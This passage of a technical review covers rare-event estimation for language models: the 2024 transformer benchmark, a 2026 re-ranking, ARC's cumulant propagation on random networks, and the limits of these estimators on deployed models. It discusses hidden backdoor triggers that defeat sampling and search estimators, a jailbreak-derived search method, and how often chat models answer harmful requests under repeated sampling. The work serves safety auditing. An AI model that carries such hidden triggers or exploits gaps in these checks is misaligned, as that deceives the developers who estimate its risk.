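When a listener at Hilton's talk asked why the scores for QLD were "all over the place", Hilton answered that some input distributions may be much harder than others. This makes the averages sensitive to the choice of distributions. MHIS's lead over ITGIS on four layers is 0.44, and icl alone contributes 0.22 of it. With a different set of eight distributions, the lead could easily have been half or twice as large.

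### The 2026 ranking

Parulekar and Liu left out GLD, added GA-AMLS and scored each method's estimates without adjusting them. The table gives their average SPB losses. At α = 2, SPB loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito loss.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
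| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on 19 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. QLD had the lowest loss on hex and english for both deeper models, and ITGIS had the lowest on icl for the two-layer model. The near tie between GA-AMLS and QLD on the two-layer model comes entirely from hex, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273. Over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD averaged 52.

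These losses correspond to large errors. If an estimator were off by the same factor on every target, a loss of 17 would mean a factor of about 110, a loss of 28 a factor of about 250, and a loss of 51 a factor of about 750. QLD's loss of 67 on the one-layer model corresponds to a factor of nearly 1,300. The worst estimates raise these averages, so the error on a typical target is smaller. But the factors in the 2024 results were only 5 to 9, which shows how much the fitted correction reduced the errors.

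At α = 2, QLD had the lowest loss on all 24 combinations. Its errors are mostly overestimates, which this score penalizes lightly. On most combinations its loss was between 3 and 7, about the same as from overestimating every target by a factor of 50 to 3,000. GA-AMLS is closer to the true values on average but sometimes falls far below them, and a few of these large underestimates can determine its whole score.

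On english with the four-layer model, its average loss was 7,760 at α = 2. A single target with a reference probability of about 7×10^-7 and an estimate close to zero would be enough to produce that average, even if the other 255 estimates were perfect. At α = 1.5, the same miss would add only about 3 to an average of 22.

The reversal between GA-AMLS and QLD also occurs with the older scores, so the new loss did not cause it. Parulekar and Liu report that GA-AMLS beats QLD on log-space squared error for all three models and loses to it on Itakura–Saito loss. Random variation between runs does not explain the reversal either. They ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets, and differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, so a method usually makes a similar error each time it is run on the same target.

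Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on its use. QLD's overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks, while GA-AMLS suits cases where false alarms do more harm. This fits the scores but slightly overstates QLD's advantage, because multiplying any estimator's results by a safety factor makes it more cautious. Suppose GA-AMLS is 1,000 times too low on one target and exactly right on another. The Itakura–Saito losses are 992 and 0. After multiplying both estimates by 100, they are 6.7 and 3.6. The correction has limits, since an estimate that was a million times too low would still be 10,000 times too low. Still, a fair test of QLD's value for audits would compare it with GA-AMLS plus a safety factor chosen in advance.

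### Why the order changed

The search methods fell mostly because of how zeros are treated. The fitted correction made zero estimates nearly harmless in 2024, but each one adds a large loss under SPB. Given how the benchmark's targets are spread, an estimator that always returned zero would average roughly 600 at α = 1.5. ITGIS does no better than this on the four-layer model, where it averages 707, and MHIS's averages are 60% to 80% of the all-zero figure.

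Both rankings of the search methods can therefore be right, because they measure different things. The methods' estimates are informative to someone who knows the probabilities of similar outputs and can use them to recalibrate, as the 2024 scoring did. Without those probabilities, a user who gets a zero has no good way to turn it into a useful estimate.

The correction also affects the comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS. It removes any constant bias but not the variation in error between targets, which is smaller for QLD. In the repeated runs, the standard deviation of the errors across targets was 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude for QLD and 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS. With a fitted correction, QLD might well have beaten GA-AMLS even on a symmetric score. Parulekar and Liu rank the methods on raw estimates, so it is unknown where GA-AMLS would have placed in the 2024 ranking.

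The remaining difference is the repaired error in QLD's code. The error affected the search for the shortest vector that produces the target. That vector lies exactly on the boundary set by at least one competing token, so such code normally accepts points slightly outside the boundary to allow for rounding error. The public code applied this tolerance in the wrong direction, so it rejected points just inside the boundary and counted the correct answer as a violation.

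Wu and Hilton mentioned tolerance bugs in a footnote and thought they were harmless. Parulekar and Liu report that QLD does better with the repaired code than it did in the 2024 paper. The repair can't explain why the search methods fell so far, since their losses at α = 1.5 are three to fifteen times QLD's and come largely from zeros. It could matter more for the original ranking, where QLD trailed MHIS by only 0.15 on one layer and ITGIS by 0.24 on four. Running the repaired code under the 2024 scoring would take little compute and would show whether those gaps remain.

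### Whether the methods had equal computation

The 2024 budget was nominally 65,536 model calls per target for each method, but the methods used different amounts of computation. MHIS exceeded the budget by half because of its burn-in. Both search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, also need a backward pass for every input, which usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. By that rule of thumb, ITGIS used about three times the arithmetic of 65,536 forward passes, and MHIS used about four and a half times.

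QLD needs no backward passes and can reuse the same sample for many targets. For 256 targets, it makes 65,536 model calls in all, while ITGIS makes about 17 million and MHIS about 25 million. For a single catastrophe, QLD can't reuse its sample, so the computation it needs is much closer to that of the search methods. More computation would probably not have changed QLD's place in the 2024 ranking, since Wu and Hilton found that its performance levels off below that of the search methods.

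GA-AMLS is in a different class. Parulekar and Liu measured the following costs per target on the two-layer model.

| Method | Seconds | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 | 3.3×10^12 |
| ITGIS | 72 | 2.3×10^13 |
| MHIS | 132 | 6.9×10^13 |
| GA-AMLS | 408 | about 3×10^15 |

The operation count for ITGIS leaves out its backward passes, and including them would raise it to about 7×10^13. The counts for QLD and GA-AMLS leave out the sample of activations that all targets share. Including that sample would multiply QLD's count several times for a single target but would hardly change the count for GA-AMLS, which is around 40 times that of MHIS and 800 to 1,000 times that of QLD.

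GA-AMLS uses a lot of compute because it makes tens of millions of moves per target. After each move, it has to compute the logits of all 48,262 tokens, which takes about 50 million operations, roughly a seventh of a forward pass through the two-layer model.

With the same amount of computation, naive sampling could run the two-layer model on about eight million inputs. An output with a probability of 10^-6 would appear about eight times, which is enough to estimate its probability to within about 35%. That is much more accurate than GA-AMLS usually is. The chance of the output appearing at all would be slightly better than even at a probability of 10^-7 and only 8% at 10^-8, so GA-AMLS is still useful for the rarest targets.

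GA-AMLS fares worse against naive sampling when there are many targets. Estimating all 256 targets for one combination of model and distribution takes as much arithmetic as about two billion forward passes, nearly half of the 2^32 that produced the reference probabilities. Counting over two billion inputs would estimate a probability of 10^-8 to within about 22%, and would cover every token in the vocabulary at once. The gap is smaller in seconds, since GA-AMLS performs its operations faster than the search methods do. In the 408 seconds GA-AMLS takes for one target, naive sampling might process about a million inputs, rather than the eight million that equal arithmetic would allow. Even so, on models this small, GA-AMLS uses a lot of computation to estimate what brute force could measure directly.

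GA-AMLS should compare better on computation in larger models, because a forward pass takes more computation with every added layer. The computation for each GA-AMLS move depends on the width of the final activations and the size of the vocabulary, but not on the number of layers. GA-AMLS needed about the same amount of arithmetic on all three transformers. Parulekar and Liu recommend it only where its lower bias matters more than speed.

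In the 2026 paper's comparisons, no other method has as large a budget as GA-AMLS. The search methods are most likely to benefit from a larger budget, because more samples give them more chances to find a triggering input and avoid an estimate of zero. MHIS might have done considerably better with 40 times as many steps.

### What the 2024 result says about ARC's programme

Of the four methods in the 2024 paper, QLD was the most serious attempt at the kind of estimator ARC wants, one that needs no examples of the behaviour. It performed worse than the search methods that ARC included for comparison. On a plain reading, this is a negative result for the programme. It is far from conclusive, because it came from the first experiments in a continuing line of work, but the paper is not evidence that ARC's approach works.

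ARC describes the same result more hopefully, calling QLD "an early proof of concept" while acknowledging that importance sampling did better. Hilton said in 2025 that black-box methods (meaning the two searches) were ahead for now, but that QLD still gave a significant benefit over naive sampling. When a listener suggested that ARC did not yet have the right algorithm, Hilton agreed that it had not shown that its ideas work for realistic transformers.

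The disagreement here is mostly about which comparison to use, not about the facts. Naive sampling, which here amounts to the constant guess, is easy to beat. QLD's loss was 32% lower than the constant guess's on one-layer models and 18% lower on four-layer models, so its advantage shrank as the models became slightly more realistic.

A better defence of the programme is that QLD was a weak test of it. Hilton described the method as "a little bit ad hoc". He and Wu had been trying to model the logits as Gaussian, found that the Gaussian did not fit the tails, and kept the part that helped, splitting the activations in two. QLD also looks only at the final layer, whereas the methods ARC hopes to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers. Hilton called the division between black-box and white-box methods somewhat arbitrary, since the searches use gradients, which also depend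 on the model's internals. The defeat of such a simple method is little evidence about more sophisticated ones, though a victory would not have been much evidence either.

The 2026 results support one of ARC's practical arguments, that an estimator should not depend on finding a triggering input. They don't settle the matter in ARC's favour, even though both leading methods work from activations. ARC suggested in 2024 that researchers could adapt multilevel splitting to language models, but it is looking for estimates deduced from the model's structure. GA-AMLS is a sampling method and uses no information about how the earlier layers produce the activations.

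Hilton said the team still had theoretical reasons to expect white-box methods to come out ahead eventually. He thought the main obstacle was that a trained model contains a lot of structure, all of which a deductive estimator would have to find and use. ARC therefore turned to networks with random weights, which have no learned structure.

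## Random networks, where calculation can beat sampling

The main result of that change of direction so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), which presents a way to calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the transformer benchmark. Hilton is an author of both papers.) On wide, fairly shallow networks with random weights, the calculation is more accurate than naive sampling for the same amount of arithmetic, and it does especially well on rare events.

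### The setting

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The input is a list of n independent standard normal numbers, where n is the network's width. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by an n × n matrix of weights and applies an activation function to every result. The default activation function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A final matrix produces n outputs. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, and the networks are not trained.

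The task is to estimate the mean of each output of a particular network over random inputs, given the network's weights. This mean averages to zero over all random networks, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive. It usually isn't zero for a single network, so an estimator has to use that network's actual weights. Estimating a probability is a special case of this task.

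### One layer of the calculation

Christiano and colleagues introduced the method, called cumulant propagation, in their 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. Cumulants are statistics that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three neurons' deviations from their means. When all three are the same neuron, it measures skew. In a normal distribution, all cumulants of third order and above are zero, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

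Cumulant propagation starts from the known cumulants of the input and works out those of each layer from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order K. With K = 2, the first layer of a ReLU network of width 256 goes as follows:

1. Multiply by the weights. If the incoming means are μ and the covariance matrix is Σ, the new means are Wμ and the new covariance matrix is WΣWᵀ. Here each neuron gets a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2, and two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 0.125 in either direction.
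2. Compute each neuron's mean after the ReLU, treating its value before the ReLU as normal. For mean m and standard deviation s this is m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution function. The result is 0.56.
3. Compute each variance in the same way. The mean square after the ReLU is 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.56², or 0.68.
4. Multiply each covariance by the average slope of the ReLU at both neurons. The slope is one when a neuron is on and zero when it is off, so its average here is one half, and a covariance of 0.125 becomes 0.031.

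The four steps then repeat with the next matrix. For each second-layer neuron, the calculation adds up 256 means of about 0.56, each multiplied by its own random weight, and the total is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. These random weights make the means differ from neuron to neuron and from network to network.

Step 4 keeps only the first term of an infinite series. Adding the next term would change 0.031 to 0.032, and such errors shrink as the network gets wider because the covariances do. The same shortcut works badly for variances, which don't shrink with width. In step 3, it would give 0.5 instead of 0.68. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately at every order. When they removed this and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

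The calculation is exact for one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the values entering each ReLU are only approximately normal. Each is a sum of many terms with unrelated random weights, so the central limit theorem applies, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider. Setting K to 3 or 4 accounts for the largest remaining deviations from normality but takes more computation. A layer of width n has n³ third-order cumulants, or about 17 million at width 256, though compressing them cuts computing time by a factor of roughly n.

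### The guarantee

Naive sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same order of error in time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

The proof assumes independent normal weights, a fixed number of layers and a width n that tends to infinity. The error is averaged over random networks, so it can be larger for an individual network. The tolerance ε² must shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. At width 256, 1/n² is the accuracy that naive sampling reaches with 65,536 inputs, so the proven speed-up applies to fairly precise estimates. For looser tolerances, the theorem shows only that the method matches sampling, up to a constant factor.

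The activation function must also be a polynomial, which ReLU is not. Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover their main experiments. The theorem also leaves the constant factors unspecified, and these could cancel the advantage at any realistic width.

### The experiments

Wu and colleagues therefore measured the error on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five sets of random weights for each configuration. They computed reference values from 2^34 (about 17 billion) random inputs, four times as many as in the transformer benchmark. They compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations.

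At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than naive sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method was less accurate than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on naive sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

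The method's error fell with width n roughly as 1/n^K, as the theory predicts. It rose with the number of layers L roughly as L^K, whereas sampling error doesn't depend on depth. The method did badly in narrow, deep networks, where raising K could make it worse.

The operation counts make the method look somewhat better than it is in practice, because they leave out redundant work that the existing code does and a better implementation would avoid. In actual running time, the method still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's own account of the paper, reports that it often lost because nobody had seriously optimised the code.

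Depth is the more basic problem. AIcrowd says that the paper's methods break down as depth grows. It runs a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), one participant's write-up, describes an entry for networks of width 1,024 and depth 16 that gives 75% of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and 25% to sampling. This single entry is unverified, but the participant evidently still found sampling useful at that depth.

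### Rare threshold events

To test the method on low probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network of width 256 with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is the probability of exceeding 3. They used 205 sets of random weights, grouped by how rare the event was. They set K to 3, which made the method use as much computation as naive sampling with 5,695 inputs.

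Naive sampling with that budget becomes worse than always guessing zero once the probability drops below 1/5,695, or about 1.8×10^-4. At a probability a hundred times lower, about 1.8×10^-6, cumulant propagation still had a relative error of under 30%. Sampling would need about six million inputs, or 1,100 times the budget, to do as well. Cumulant propagation beat every other method tested down to a probability of about 2×10^-8, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

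One rival method fitted a normal curve to sampled values of the neuron, much as GLD does with logits. Another also measured the skew from the samples. Including the skew improved the estimates, and calculating it from the weights improved them more than measuring it did. To show why such a small quantity matters, the following figures use the first correction for skew to the normal distribution, P(z > t) ≈ 1 − Φ(t) + (κ/6)(t² − 1)φ(t), where t is the threshold in standard deviations above the mean and κ is the skewness.

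| Threshold t | Normal | Skewness +0.05 | Skewness −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 1.35×10^-3 | 1.65×10^-3 | 1.05×10^-3 |
| 5 | 2.9×10^-7 | 5.8×10^-7 | −1×10^-8 |

A skewness of 0.05 barely changes the middle of the distribution but doubles the probability at five standard deviations. The impossible negative value in the last column shows the method's limits. The correction grows relative to the normal tail as the threshold rises, so a series cut off after a few terms eventually becomes useless. This is probably why the advantage runs out for the rarest events.

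### The matching sampling principle

The paper is a test case for a much broader conjecture, which Hilton called the matching sampling principle in his October 2025 talk: if random sampling can estimate a mathematical quantity, a "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate it at least as well. His intuition is that sampling is a blind search, so an algorithm that uses the structure of the problem should do no worse.

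"Mechanistic" here means deductive. When an output is large, sampling relies on the assumption that whatever made it large is also present in untested inputs, without identifying the cause. A mechanistic algorithm is not allowed to make this assumption. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network with 2^n possible inputs, for which a simple argument predicts an average output of zero. Suppose an estimator runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further information should return 100/2^n, because it has evidence about only those hundred inputs. To return 1, it would need a reason why the other inputs should behave the same way.

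For this purpose, the principle allows a string of advice describing structure that the estimator could not find efficiently by itself. Hilton's example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a network. In ARC's formal version, the advice can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights, and the estimator must match the squared error of sampling without taking more time. To prevent the advice from just containing the answer, ARC splits the input in two and asks for a separate average for each value of the first part, which generally makes too many answers to write down. A more practical variant requires an algorithm that monitors the network's training and produces the advice in about the time training takes.

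Wu and colleagues point out that the conjecture would make it possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

A counterexample would be a type of network, with particular weights, for which sampling works and no short advice lets a deductive estimator match it. Establishing one would be hard because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and because failing to find good advice doesn't prove that none exists. Michael Winer, a co-author of the paper, writes in the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that when a heuristic argument fails, ARC claims a more sophisticated one would explain the failure. The principle is therefore difficult to test, since no single bad result can refute it.

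Even for random MLPs, nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows, or as the required precision increases at a fixed width. The successes so far are also mostly on random problems, such as the random logic formulas and random matrices covered in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case where someone has to identify structure and pass it on as advice, and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag".

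### Why no search was needed

On random MLPs, a method that never looks for a triggering input beat everything it was compared with, whereas on the transformers of the 2024 benchmark, the methods that searched for such inputs beat QLD, which relied on presumed independence. Wu and colleagues did not include importance sampling or multilevel splitting in their comparison on random MLPs. Both might do well there, since normally distributed inputs are easy to shift towards a threshold. Calculation therefore beat naive sampling and extrapolation from samples, but we don't know whether it would beat a good search. Hilton says that the strongest forms of the principle would require beating any sampling method.

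The calculation works because random weights are unrelated to one another. Sums of many unrelated terms are close to normal, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can destroy this property because it adjusts the weights together. Suppose three neurons each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and training has made the third always equal to the product of the other two. Every mean and covariance is zero, as if the three were independent, and assuming independence would give a probability of 1/8 that all three are +1. The true probability is 1/4, or zero if the third neuron is instead minus the product. The third-order cumulant differs from its value under independence, but in the same construction with ten neurons, no cumulant below the tenth order does, and at width 256 there are far too many tenth-order cumulants to compute.

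Such a correlation among ten neurons is so unlikely in a random network that the method can ignore it, but in a trained network it may be what produces the rare output. The Alignment Research Center therefore expects that, for trained networks, the method will need advice about which higher-order cumulants to track, updated at each step of training.

In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using a calculated loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights are no longer random once training begins.

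The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest. Its proposed replacement takes a compressed description of the network as advice, but in 2025 ARC still had no efficient way to turn that description into an estimate unless the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

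## What separates the benchmark from a deployed model

The transformers in the 2024 benchmark are trained, unlike the random ones above, but they still differ greatly from a model in commercial use. Their inputs are strings of unrelated tokens, the rare event is the output of one harmless token, and the deepest model has four layers. Each of these simplifications helps some estimators more than others.

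### Prompts with correlated tokens

In real text, each token depends on the ones around it. ITGIS cannot handle this as it stands, because it gives every position a separate distribution. MHIS assumes independent tokens only for convenience. It compares p(x′) with p(x) to decide whether to move from an input x to a proposed input x′, and when tokens are independent, this comparison involves only the token that changed.

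Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution. Such a model generates each token with a probability that depends on the tokens before it, so p(x) is the product of these probabilities. ITGIS could tilt the generator's probabilities at each step and still compute its weights, although its scores would still not account for interactions between tokens. MHIS would have to run the generator on every proposal, since replacing one token changes the probabilities of all later tokens.

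That is feasible, but the walk would probably slow down. To get from "New York" to "Los Angeles" one word at a time, it has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles". If these are a million times less likely than either city, and the target's logit doesn't offset this, the walk will accept such a step about once in a million proposals. Replacing several words at once would help, but only if there is a good way to choose them.

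Developers can sample from a log of real users' prompts but cannot compute how probable any particular prompt was, which both search methods require. GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS need only the samples, but their accuracy is less certain. A log might mix Python questions with letters in Spanish, and the activations would then probably form clusters, which a single fitted distribution describes badly. Developers could group similar prompts, estimate the probability within each group, and average the results weighted by group size, but each estimate would then rely on fewer samples. Dividing 65,536 activations into 16 equal groups would leave QLD with 17 million pairs per group, or 268 million in all, instead of 4.3 billion.

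*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers a partial fix by generating prompts whose tokens can depend on one another. It draws a single vector of normally distributed numbers for each prompt and converts it into a token at each position by choosing the nearest one. The prompts still don't resemble natural text. Any given token is equally likely at every position, so "the" is as likely to end a prompt as to begin one. The researchers also choose a scale setting that changes how probable each prompt is, so the estimate depends partly on that choice.

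### Behaviour that takes more than one token

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token events are unrealistic, because a developer concerned about a particular token could filter it out. They worry about behaviours that involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world, such as forming a plan and carrying it out.

Under argmax decoding, a whole reply is still a fixed function of the prompt, so the definition Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] applies, but the estimators don't carry over. ITGIS, MHIS and GLD all use the target's logit, and a paragraph has no single logit. QLD needs a convex region of activation space where the target has the highest logit, and GA-AMLS needs a score for how close an activation is to producing the target. Both use only the last position of the prompt, which doesn't by itself determine what the model will write 200 tokens later.

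Most deployed models also choose their tokens at random, and some recent work concentrates on that randomness by fixing the prompt. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a completion as the product of its next-token probabilities, so the probability of any one completion is easy to compute. The total probability of a harmful behaviour is harder to compute, because a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 10^468 completions of 100 tokens, and the behaviour may include an enormous number of them. As Parulekar and Liu describe the method, it moves from one whole completion to another under a distribution tilted towards the rare ones, much as MHIS moves between prompts. This removes the single-token limit but requires generating full replies repeatedly. Because the prompt is fixed, the result is a rate for one prompt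 and not for a population of users.

Steering a reply towards the event while the model is still writing requires a score for unfinished text. The ideal score is the probability that the reply will end in the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this score is the same probability the researchers want to estimate. They could train another model to approximate the score, but they would have very few examples of a rare event to train it on.

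### Letting a second model define the event

Wu and Hilton give a formal definition for a long output, buggy code, as the event that GPT-4 ends its answer with "YES" when asked about bugs. This turns a long behaviour back into a short one, because the model and its judge together form one large function from a prompt to a verdict. QLD or GA-AMLS could in principle work on the judge's final activations. The search methods would lose their gradients, because the judge reads discrete tokens, which don't change smoothly with the prompt. MHIS could propose replacements without a gradient, but it would waste many more steps.

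The weakness is that the estimate then concerns the verdict and not the behaviour. Suppose that the behaviour has probability p, and that the judge catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs. The probability of a "YES" is

sp + f(1 − p).

If p is 10^-9, s is one half and f is one in 10,000, this comes to about 10^-4, and only one in 200,000 flagged outputs is a real case. Even a perfect estimator would return 10^-4, which is 100,000 times p. Missing half the real cases does little harm by comparison. For the verdict to be informative, f must be well below 10^-9, and even showing that it is below 10^-9 would take about three billion harmless outputs with no false alarms. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* states the general condition that a learned scorer's threshold must correctly separate events from non-events across all the relevant outputs.

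Wu and Hilton propose defining a catastrophe so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident. This could greatly lower f if the judge applies the definition correctly. The search methods allow another check because they produce actual outputs, so a person could read the flagged ones, discard the false alarms and add up the weights of the rest. This works if a fair share of the flagged outputs are real, but not if only one in 200,000 is.

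### Behaviour that training has suppressed

The benchmark's targets are randomly selected tokens. A target such as "tree" is rare only because few inputs lead to it, not because anyone trained the models to avoid it. A harmful behaviour in a deployed model is rare partly because developers looked for it and trained the model to avoid it. The remaining cases are the ones their search missed, so an estimator that searches in a similar way will have more trouble finding them. This is a particular problem for MHIS, whose proposal step comes from a known jailbreaking algorithm.

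A hidden trigger is even harder for these methods to handle. The logit of an ordinary rare token probably changes gradually from one input to another, and an estimator can use that gradual change. The model in Hilton's example, which behaves well until it detects the year 2032, might have an internal switch that stays off for all 65,536 sampled inputs. QLD only recombines values from the sample, so the switch would also be off in its 4.3 billion synthetic activations. GA-AMLS scales its moves to the variation in the sample, so it would hardly move in a direction that never varied. The search methods also fail if the logit doesn't change until the whole trigger is present. A trigger of four specific tokens is one of 5×10^18 combinations, and the gradient would not help find it.

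A wider input distribution ensures the trigger has some probability, but it doesn't make the switch easier to detect. ARC has proposed addressing this with advice gathered during training, but that approach remains unproven.

The small transformers would at least allow a direct test. Researchers could train one to output a chosen token whenever three particular words appear at fixed positions. If the input distribution draws the word at each position independently from a thousand equally likely words, the trigger has a probability of 10^-9. A four-word trigger would have a probability of 10^-12, which is far too small to measure by brute force but still known in advance. The main complication is that the token might also appear without the trigger.

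### What the hash example proves

Wu and Hilton's main theoretical caveat to their own results is the SHA-256 example, in which a search is hopeless but treating the output bits as coin flips easily gives an estimate of 2^-256. Estimating a probability therefore does not always require finding an example, so the search methods that did best in the benchmark cannot do best on every possible model.

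The hash example doesn't prove that the existing activation methods would do any better. With 65,536 samples, QLD's smallest nonzero estimate is 1/2^32, or about 2×10^-10, so for a particular hash it would almost certainly return zero, just as importance sampling would. The figure of 2^-256 comes from people's knowledge that hashes look random, not from a distribution fitted to activations. GA-AMLS can return estimates that small, but they would be right only if its independent coordinates happened to match the hash's independent bits.

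The estimate of 2^-256 is also correct only as an average over all hashes. Suppose the input distribution chooses evenly among 2^100 inputs. These can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^256 possible hashes, so nearly every hash has a true probability of zero, and the others have a probability of at least 2^-100. The estimate is therefore wrong for every hash, though it is still the best answer for someone who knows nothing about which hashes can occur.

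That ignorance is dangerous if someone else knows more. A person could pick one of the inputs, compute its hash, and build a model that misbehaves whenever it computes that hash. The true probability of misbehavior would then be at least 2^-100, about 10^47 times the estimate. Treating the output as random is reasonable only if the choice of target was independent of the inputs, and a deliberately hidden trigger violates this condition.

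### Four layers and beyond

The benchmark's only evidence about scale comes from comparing its three models. The table, calculated from Wu and Hilton's averages, shows how much each method reduced the Itakura–Saito loss relative to the constant guess.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 32% | 19% | 18% |
| ITGIS | 45% | 35% | 27% |
| MHIS | 38% | 36% | 44% |

Three points are too few to establish that QLD and ITGIS weaken as models grow and that MHIS does not, because very different curves fit the same points. If QLD lost the same number of percentage points with each doubling of depth, the best-fitting line would reach zero at about 18 layers, which is shallow for a large language model. But a curve that levels off passes through all three of QLD's points and never drops below 17%.

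The averages also hide opposite trends. On the english inputs, the share of the loss that ITGIS removed rose with depth, from 24% to 53% to 63%. On the four-layer model, MHIS removed from 8% of the loss (on camel) to 78% (on icl), so the rise in its average from 36% to 44% could easily come from the choice of inputs. Each depth has only one trained model, and a second four-layer model with different starting weights might have given different figures.

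The models also vary in only one main dimension, depth. All three have the same width, vocabulary and training data, and none has had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Parulekar and Liu say it is untested whether the Student-t distribution in GA-AMLS would still fit at modern scale.

### Working without reference probabilities

A deployed estimator would have to run uncorrected, because the 2024 correction needs reference probabilities to fit its three numbers. Scoring an estimator also requires them, so although developers can decide in advance how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate, they cannot compute which estimator does better by that standard on their own model. They would have to assume that a ranking from the small transformers still applies.

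Raw estimates are hard to interpret. Most of QLD's scores imply overestimates of 50 to 3,000 times. If errors of that size carried over to a larger model, an estimate of 10^-6 could mean a true probability anywhere between 3×10^-10 and 2×10^-8.

Fitting the correction to outputs common enough to count would only partly solve the problem. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's overestimates become much larger for the rarest targets, so a developer would have to guess how quickly the error grows beyond the measured range. The search methods need a constant to replace their zeros, but they return zero most often for the rarest outputs, so a developer could learn little about the right constant from the common ones.

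To choose between QLD and GA-AMLS, a developer would also need a rough idea of how rare the output is, which is what both methods are meant to estimate. When overestimates and underestimates were counted equally, GA-AMLS did better on all three models for targets with 50 to 199 reference hits. For more common targets, QLD was competitive or better on some models.

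## Checking estimates on larger language models

Most research on rare outputs of larger models estimates a different probability from the benchmark's. Wu and Hilton draw the prompt at random and make the model's reply deterministic. Later researchers usually fix a prompt c, let the model choose its tokens at random, and ask how often the reply y shows some behaviour:

Q(c) = Pr[h(y) = 1], for y sampled from the model given c.

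Here h is a judge, often another language model, that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

The two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose one prompt in a million always makes a model give harmful advice and no other prompt ever does. A random prompt then leads to harm with probability 10^-6, but Q(c) is 1 for that prompt and 0 for the rest. Now suppose that in a second model, Q(c) is 10^-6 for every prompt. The overall risk is the average of Q(c) over the prompts that users send, so the two models would do the same amount of harm. However, a study of a few hundred fixed prompts would almost certainly miss the danger in the first model, and argmax decoding would hide it in the second. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe fixed-prompt estimation as complementary to their own work.

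Fixing the prompt makes importance sampling easier because researchers can compute the exact probability of any reply, and therefore its weight. Checking the final estimate is harder, because a single reply may take hundreds of forward passes, which makes sampling four billion replies per prompt impractical.

### Counting hits in a larger sample

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates by drawing more samples. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and sent them without a jailbreak to five chat models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 10,000 replies to each request and counted those that a judge model scored at 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and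 17.9%.

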